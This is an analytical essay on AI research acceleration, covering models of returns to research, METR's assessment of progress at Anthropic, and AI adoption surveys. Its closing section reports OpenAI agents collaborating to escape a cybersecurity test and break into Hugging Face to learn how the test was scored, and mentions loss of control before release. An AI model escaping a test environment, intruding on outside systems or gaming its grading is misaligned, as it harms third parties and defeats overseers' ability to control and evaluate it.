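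In reality, companies would continue to buy chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second feedback loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. The two loops together could produce explosive growth even if neither was strong enough alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loop to be slower, and limits on electricity and capital in the wider economy would constrain it.

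### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate $r$ before AI takes over their jobs. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the extra research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If $g_R$ and $g_A$ are the growth rates of effort and efficiency, then $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$, and so

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}.$$

For example, if research effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every ten, $r$ is 1.2.

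Epoch AI has made the most detailed estimates of this kind, which Eth and Davidson report. The central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For computer vision, Epoch AI measured research effort by counting paper authors, which assumes that all authors are equally productive. It also measured how efficiently developers could train a vision system, but the feedback loop depends on how efficiently they can run an AI researcher and how good that researcher is.

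From this and other evidence, Eth and Davidson guess that $r$ is between about 1 and 4 while hardware is growing, and between about 0.5 and 2 if it stops growing. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30 to 60 per cent, assuming that AI research is fully automated, hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes.

Davidson and Houlden start from the computer vision figure and adjust it step by step:

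| Adjustment | Estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers have no new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final estimate depends mostly on the adjustments, which nearly triple the original estimate and then cut the result by more than two-thirds. In the first adjustment, Davidson and Houlden multiply by 2, a compromise between about 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With the other steps unchanged, using 1.7 would have made the final estimate almost exactly 1, and using 2.5 would have made it 1.5. To reflect the uncertainty, they allow any value from 0.4 to 3.6.

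Their simulations combine this range with the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements alone would squeeze at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of at least ten years. For both estimates, they assume that nobody pauses to check whether the systems are safe. They think a 30-fold speed-up over a whole year would require a major change in how AI works. Their results are less extreme than the takeoff in *AI 2027*, but they give roughly a 20 per cent chance of an even faster one.

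### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating while AI does only part of the research. They measure its strength as the product of three quantities: the return to research $g_A/g_R$, the increase in research effort from each ECI point, and the number of ECI points that a given gain in software efficiency produces. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even without more people or chips.

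They set the return to research at 1, because estimates suggest that software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Epoch AI's data suggest that multiplying software efficiency by the mathematical constant $e$ (about 2.7, used to simplify the formula) adds 6.5 ECI points. The loop therefore reaches the threshold if each ECI point adds at least $1/6.5$, or about 15 per cent, to research effort.

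Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the figure so far is about 9 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

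This puts the strength of the loop at about 0.6. A loop that weak can't sustain an acceleration, but it can amplify progress from other sources. Each improvement leads to another about 0.6 times as large, which leads to another, and the total is more than twice the original.

The result is sensitive to how fast software efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold growth a year, counting every stage of development. With this figure and nothing else changed, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop is already strong enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return to research and raise the threshold again.

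In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also think the feedback is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over past models may understate the effect of the next one.

An acceleration might also be narrow. AI could become extremely good at making code run faster while still struggling to invent new kinds of AI. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. If the code that runs a model on its chips is already 50 per cent efficient, for instance, its efficiency can at most double. Even without such a limit, if a process has two equally expensive parts and AI makes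 one almost free, the total cost only halves. Cunningham and Shetty expect progress to come in spurts that end when the easy part is finished, unless AI learns to improve the hard part too.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more sceptical. Smith reports that they found each unit of AI progress takes more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but would rule one out only if difficulty grew faster than AI's contribution to research. Ideas get harder to find at every value of $\beta$ above zero, including the values in the accelerating rows of the first table.

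### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from asking about different times. Cunningham and colleagues calculate what AI adds to research that people still largely direct, while Davidson and Houlden assume that AI has replaced every researcher. The feedback could be too weak today and strong enough after full automation, in which case both would be right. It could also be strong at first, while AI finds the easy improvements, and weaken later.

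The estimates also divide the credit for past progress differently. Researchers, chips and AI models have improved or become more numerous at the same time. If we measure research effort by counting people, we may give them credit for discoveries that depended on having more chips, and so overestimate what AI labour could do without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues count computing power as an input, but they have no data on how much AI companies spend on running AI for research, so they have to guess how much weight to give it.

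Past data can't show what happens when labour grows enormously and hardware stays the same, because this has never happened. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could test it on a small scale by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. As this would be expensive, they propose using AI labour in place of people, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Managers might guess badly, but they have information that outsiders currently lack.

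## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

In the autumn of 2026, METR had eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's data, including much of this inside information. METR used it to produce the estimate of a doubled pace that led the *AI 2027* team to bring its forecasts forward. METR also judged that AI was probably the main cause of the speedup.

People can cite METR's findings in support of three different claims: that AI speeds up AI research, that the speed-up is growing, and that the growth sustains itself. Suppose a drawing office buys computers and works twice as fast from then on. The computers have sped it up, but the speed-up stays the same from year to year. If the office buys better computers every year, the speed-up grows. The growth sustains itself only if the office uses its existing computers to design the better ones, and each improvement brings the next one sooner.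 METR's findings are fairly good evidence that AI speeds up research at Anthropic, weaker evidence that the speed-up is growing, and very little evidence that the growth can sustain itself.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews, covering a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones. It also saw records of training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcounts, staff surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's AI models, mostly for data analysis.

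Anthropic had finished training three of the unreleased models since July, known in the assessment as Models 2, 3 and 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR didn't try these models itself, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It relied on Anthropic's scores and dated each model by when most of the company's employees could start using it.

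METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to the assessment as quoted in Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

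METR then combined the index with evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade, such as fixing a bug until the program passes its tests. METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to less well-specified decisions, such as which line of research deserves a year's work.

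### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration as of October 2026, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

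The 80 per cent is a share of the increase in speed, not of all progress. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1. Without AI's help, Anthropic would progress at a rate of 1.2, so the help makes it about 1.7 times as fast. If the true new rate were 1.3, the help would make it about 1.2 times as fast, and if it were 3, about 2.1 times.

So far, AI mostly helps people do research instead of doing it alone. A researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. But KSL reported that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

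### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the missing material had affected them. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

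Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. A company that worries about a race has good reason to keep such details secret. That month Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it another good reason, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered.

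Outsiders can partly check the 1.9 figure, because METR published a chart of the index scores and people have already drawn their own trend lines through it. The 80 per cent figure is much harder for them to check, because it is METR's subjective estimate and rests partly on evidence they haven't seen.

The arrangement had other weaknesses. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that companies might deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. METR disclosed these problems, which are common when an assessor needs a company's permission, but they are a reason to want a second assessment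 on different terms.

### How firm is the factor of two?

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't account for several choices METR had to make, some of which change the result a lot.

Analysts have to assume how difficult the questions in the index are, because nobody can measure this directly. If the hardest questions are further apart in difficulty than analysts assume, recent models have improved more than their scores suggest, and if they are closer together, some of the acceleration disappears. When METR varied its assumption about how difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming saturated, meaning the best models get nearly every question right and few questions are left to tell them apart.

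The estimate also depends on which models are included. When METR included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4, below the published interval. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card (the document describing a model's tests) for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

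If one of the few recent models was a big step forward, it could also make the trend look steeper than it is. Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, is the obvious candidate. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different sets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fit the data quite well. METR argues against a jump with no change in slope, but a jump followed by a steeper slope is harder to rule out.

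| How the estimate was made | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's system card, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| dprkay's redrawn chart | 1.63 times, after a one-off jump |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 not surprising) |

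Every figure in the table is above 1, so the evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular amount. But all the figures use the same few years as their baseline, and METR says that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow then. If a typical rate is 20% higher than the rate in those years, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.6.

### The sceptics and the later data

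In September, two months before METR's assessment, Ramez Naam argued in a guest post for Noahpinion that the signs of an intelligence explosion were missing. For example, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The public record partly supported him. Thezvi, who disagrees with the sceptics, concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

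METR's data weaken that argument for Anthropic, since the unreleased models have continued along the steeper line. METR didn't study OpenAI, so its data don't refute what Naam said about that company. He may have been wrong to treat the models that companies sell as a good guide to the models they have, but that mistake would have been hard to avoid without inside access.

In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist posted an objection that is harder to answer in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024. Nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but questions whether AI was the cause. The best scores in the industry also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.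 Nobody credited that acceleration to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their progress roughly doubled in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests this may be the same effect arriving later. If coding agents were doubling the pace of research, we might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time, since its researchers also use them heavily. Its public scores show no second doubling.

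This explanation fits the timing better than METR's headline suggests, because METR thinks causes other than AI were important in late 2025. In METR's account, those causes produced much of the acceleration at first, and AI produces 80 per cent of it now. For both to be true, either the original boost partly faded as AI's contribution grew, or the total acceleration kept increasing. The index has too few points to show which happened.

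Nostalgebraist's explanation has gaps as well. Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025, months before its trend changed, so something else must have caused the delay, such as a later increase in the scale of the training. The comparison with OpenAI uses public scores, but some of the evidence for acceleration at Anthropic came from models that nobody outside the company had used, and the same might be true at OpenAI. METR also saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, which would be the natural data for testing the explanation, but readers can't see what METR found.

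Averages across companies can mislead in the other direction. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so as Anthropic became a larger share of the total, the total's growth would have sped up even if neither company's did. Revenue is therefore a poor way to check whether research is accelerating.

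### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic employees give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, their average estimate in October was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought and an individual's productivity differs from the company's.

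METR had already objected to this kind of evidence in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in the report gave little information about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026). The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Claims of large productivity gains from AI are harder to believe under a fair definition of "productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would mean. On one reading, it means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The article considers a gain that large very unlikely.

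If the twelvefold figure were right for some of the work, it could still be compatible with METR's estimate. Suppose half the time it takes to improve a model went to work that became 12 times as fast, and the other half went to things that stayed the same, such as waiting for training runs. The company would then progress only about 1.8 times as fast.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions but has its own problems. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and cautioned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the figure, assuming that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. He found that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's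 output in every model. Others at METR disagree. The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality, and AI can easily produce a long program where a person would have written a short one.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company was less confident in this than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy for the models, as Benzinga (2026) reported. In the private version, which METR read, the managers' central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed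 that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The difference between "just below two" and "not yet by a factor of 2" could be just wording, but METR thought that the public report understated the acceleration overall and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A legislator who relied on the public version would have learned that the acceleration had not reached a factor of 2, but not how close it was.

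### Delegating research to AI

Anthropic also has an automation index, which tracks the share of its research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. The share was 26 per cent in August, the figure Chan and colleagues cite, up from under 1 per cent six months earlier. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated the trend and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

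An extrapolation from six months of data that Anthropic rated with its own models deserves little weight. The share of work that AI does also doesn't translate directly into speed. If the 26 per cent measures working time, and Claude did all of that work instantly while people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. For research to go twice as fast, most of the gain would have to come from AI helping people with the other 74 per cent. Researchers likewise told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them.

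OpenAI reported in September, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI's claim concerns what its agents can do, so it doesn't independently confirm that the company's research has accelerated by any particular amount. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

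Tests favour what is easy to test, a point Sayash Kapoor made about GPT-4 and the bar exam that also applies to research. In July Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which tested agents on two research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

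Two cases can't establish a general limit, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the study tests the part of research that the index leaves out. An agent that can build any experiment within hours is very useful to a scientist who knows which experiment to run and whether to believe the result, but much less useful on its own. So METR's finding and the study by Kirgis and colleagues can both be right, because METR found a company whose researchers make most of those judgements themselves.

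### Does the speed-up feed itself?

Narayanan describes a chain that starts with delegating tasks to AI and ends with an intelligence explosion, and argues that no step implies the next. This is a good reason not to treat the automation index as a measure of how close we are to one. A company can delegate more and more tasks without speeding up its research if people become the bottleneck, and its research can also double in speed without accelerating further.

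But the argument shows only that the later steps can't be inferred from the earlier ones, and people can also test the later steps directly. METR did so when it measured the pace of model improvement instead of guessing it from how much code AI wrote. Sceptics therefore have less reason than they did in the summer to doubt that delegation has produced faster progress, at least at one company. Their doubt that the faster progress will produce a further acceleration is much easier to defend.

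Some evidence suggests that the speed-up has been growing. METR believes AI's contribution has increased over time, and says it might be underestimating the acceleration because there are signs that some growth rates have risen further. The self-reported gains doubled within months. Thezvi notes that the published estimate of the acceleration rose from at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.9 in about six weeks. That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because each estimate covers the whole period since October 2025, and a few high-scoring models can raise it even if the underlying speed hasn't changed.

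METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute. After seeing the internal data, it found no evidence that bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, since its understanding changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic removed the details. It concludes there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

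Even without an obstacle, the loop may not be strong enough to sustain itself. In the growth model, it can do so only if AI's contribution to research rises faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. METR measured the combined result of better AI, more staff and more computing power at a company that was increasing all three, so it couldn't observe what would happen if only the AI improved.

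More time would help separate the possibilities. The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. If the speed-up stays at 1.9, Anthropic's models should gain another 29 points over the next year. If it rises steadily and doubles by the end of that year, they should gain about 43.

After three months, however, the two paths would differ by only about one point. The chart already shows larger differences between pairs of models that dprkay thinks are versions of the same underlying model. A regulator who checked the index every quarter could therefore miss the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, and even a clear gap after a year would not show how much of it came from AI. Anthropic's own analysis, which McCandlish promised on 5 November would come in the following weeks, could help answer that if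 it includes some of the evidence that METR had to leave out.

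## Whether slow adoption also slows the dangers

Even if Anthropic's research now moves twice as fast as before, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect most of AI's effects on society to arrive only as fast as people and companies adopt it. The available figures partly support this. People have taken up AI very quickly, but companies have changed their work more slowly, and most report no effect on profits. Whether slow adoption makes AI less dangerous depends on how each harm happens, because an AI system can do some kinds of harm before any customer has used it.

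### How many firms and people use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. It has changed the question twice since 2023, so plotting the answers as one continuous series shows a sudden boom in AI use that didn't happen.

The Bureau at first asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 5.4 per cent in February 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and ended at about 10 per cent in autumn 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data*, 2026). In November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question to AI use in "any business function", so that simple tasks such as drafting emails would also count (U.S. Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

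The result for the broader question rose from 17.3 per cent when it was first asked to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks ending on 4 October 2026, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Census Bureau then replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with an executive order that Willison (2026) calls asinine in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. The next two results were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new name has made little visible difference.

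The share of firms using AI, under the "any business function" wording, rose by 7.3 percentage points in about ten and a half months. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029. Electric motors took about forty years to supply half the mechanical drive in factories, but a factory had to rebuild before it counted towards that total, whereas a firm counts towards the Census figure if one employee used a chatbot last week.

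ChatGPT has spread much faster. Its weekly users grew from 100 million in November 2023 to 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million that October, according to OpenAI announcements collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion by the end of 2025 (Hess, *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, 2026), but got there in August 2026 and reported 1.2 billion about a month later. On 2 December the company said that more than 100 million people pay, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), which is about one user in twelve. The weekly figure counts somebody who asks for one recipe the same as somebody who works with ChatGPT all day.

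### Wide use, deep use and economic effect

In late 2025, surveys put American AI adoption at 18, 41 and 78 per cent. Allen (2026) compared them in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* and found that most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the surveys count.

| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 18% | December 2025 |
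| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% | November 2025 |
| Workers who used it at work every day in the past week | 12% | November 2025 |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% | November 2025 |

About 95 per cent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but more than half of all workers are at firms with at least 250. In an economy with nine firms of ten people each and one firm of 910, if only the largest firm uses AI, 10 per cent of firms have adopted it and 91 per cent of workers have an employer that uses it. Neither figure measures how many of those workers have used it themselves.

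Deep use of AI, meaning use that changes how people do their work, is much rarer than wide use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but they averaged only an hour and a half a week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 per cent of American firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales or accounting.

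Goldman Sachs found that 86 per cent of the small businesses it surveyed in August 2026 had adopted AI, but only 18 per cent of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). The sample is not representative of small businesses in general, because everyone in it had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. In the Census figures that Willison charts, only 21 to 24 per cent of firms with fewer than 50 employees use AI.

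Economic effects are even harder to find. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, which asked 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about AI in their organisations. Of the respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent were expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 per cent. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 per cent thought it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before.

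McKinsey sells advice on turning AI into profit, so it has some reason to stress this gap. But Yotzov and colleagues found something similar. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over three years. The same executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

Someone who looks at ChatGPT's users will conclude that AI spread across the world in three years, while someone who looks at company profits will conclude that it has barely started to spread. Both are right about what they looked at, but they would be wrong to treat one figure as the speed of diffusion and use it to predict a harm that depends on another.

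Deep use could also catch up faster than it did with earlier technologies, because a supplier can change a product that people already have, without anyone rebuilding a factory. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", AI agents that run all the time and act without waiting for a request. Mediasat reports that by December they came with the $20-a-month plan worldwide and were on by default for ChatGPT's enterprise customers. But customers still decide how much to trust a dot with, and for now they have to confirm every payment it makes.

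### More code, but few more products

AI is more deeply embedded in software work than in any other kind. In a July 2026 interview in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, the writer Sebastian Mallaby said that AI was already very helpful for coding, while its use in law and call centres was just beginning. If AI had rapid economic effects anywhere, we would expect to see them in software.

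*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many current non-adopters might be using AI privately. Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180 per cent more "commits", or saved sets of changes, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases.

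The gains shrank further when the software reached the public. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but total use of new apps didn't rise, and a growing share of them had almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't discovered them yet. They also couldn't observe software that companies build for their own use, where the benefits might be larger.

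They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. People still have to review code and decide what to release, which matches the "decide, execute, deliver" model that Narayanan described to Mounk. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human work at the next, so the two are even worse substitutes than those called "poor" in the earlier table on research labour. If both had equal weight, unlimited AI output would improve the result of a single stage by only about 26 per cent. That limit rises if AI also does some of the reviewing.

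In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for others to check and accept) that each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the firm's developers and found that the average rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. After comparing developers with colleagues in the same months, the paper attributes a smaller gain to AI, about 1.46-fold. Most firms could probably expect less than this, since the company put no limit on what its developers spent on AI.

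The company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent. AI reviewers filled the gap. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which is some reassurance, although that figure wouldn't include flaws nobody has noticed.

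Part of the delay between AI's output and its effects comes from people checking the output, and a company that wants to go faster has an incentive to check less. This weakens one reason for thinking that slow adoption is safe.

### Harms that grow with adoption

An AI system can't replace a clerk at a company that doesn't use it. Bonney and colleagues found that job cuts were more common at firms that used AI across many functions and had invested in changing their operations. After accounting for those factors, they found no significant link between job cuts and how far workers used AI in their own tasks. The first finding may not be causal, since a firm that already planned to shrink might also invest more in AI. But it suggests that job losses depend on extensive use of AI, so a government tracking surveys of AI adoption would probably get some warning.

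People have tended to expect job losses from AI too early. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year. Tinkoff and colleagues found that only about half as many reported a year later that it had.

Faulty decisions also become more common as more people use AI, but their spread requires much less reorganisation. The sepsis tool that missed two-thirds of cases could only mislead doctors in hospitals that had installed it, whereas a patient can ask ChatGPT about chest pain without installing anything. OpenAI says more people now ask ChatGPT about health and money, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. If bad advice led one in 100,000 weekly users to make a serious mistake, 12,000 people would make one every week. Because ChatGPT's users all rely on the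 same company's product, one faulty update could affect many of them within days.

Sectoral regulators can deal with much of this, but they have less of a hold on advice that people get at home.

### Harms that need only a few users

Misuse depends on the most dangerous users, and average adoption tells us almost nothing about them. If one in ten million of ChatGPT's weekly users wanted to build a weapon, there would be 120 of them. Their success would depend on their skill, their materials and what the model could and would help with, not on whether 25 or 75 per cent of American firms had adopted AI.

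Slow adoption can even make misuse worse, because many of the defenders are ordinary organisations. A criminal gang can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital might need a year to approve it, buy it and train its staff. By October 2026 about 41 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI for something, but the rate was little more than half that among small firms, which often have nobody in charge of security.

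Old software might be especially slow to benefit. He and colleagues found that AI raised developers' output by 44 per cent in codebases started since 2022, but by 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. If AI helps people fix security flaws in the same uneven way, attackers will most easily stay ahead in the systems that organisations have neglected longest.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers don't have to wait for diffusion, but they could reply that some defences don't have to either. A browser maker that uses AI to find a flaw in its browser can send the repair to everyone who has the browser, including hospitals that have never bought an AI product. This kind of harm depends on how quickly repairs reach the systems under attack, which none of the adoption surveys measure.

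### Harms that can start before release

Loss of control and model theft can happen before a model has any customers. Somebody could steal an unreleased model's files and run the model without the developer's safeguards. The model might also act outside the limits its developer set.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked together to get out of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the attack, reported that about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers.

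The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. Adoption figures gave no sign of the attack. In the Census survey covering the two weeks to 12 July, 21.5 per cent of American firms used AI, and in the next survey 21.8 per cent did.

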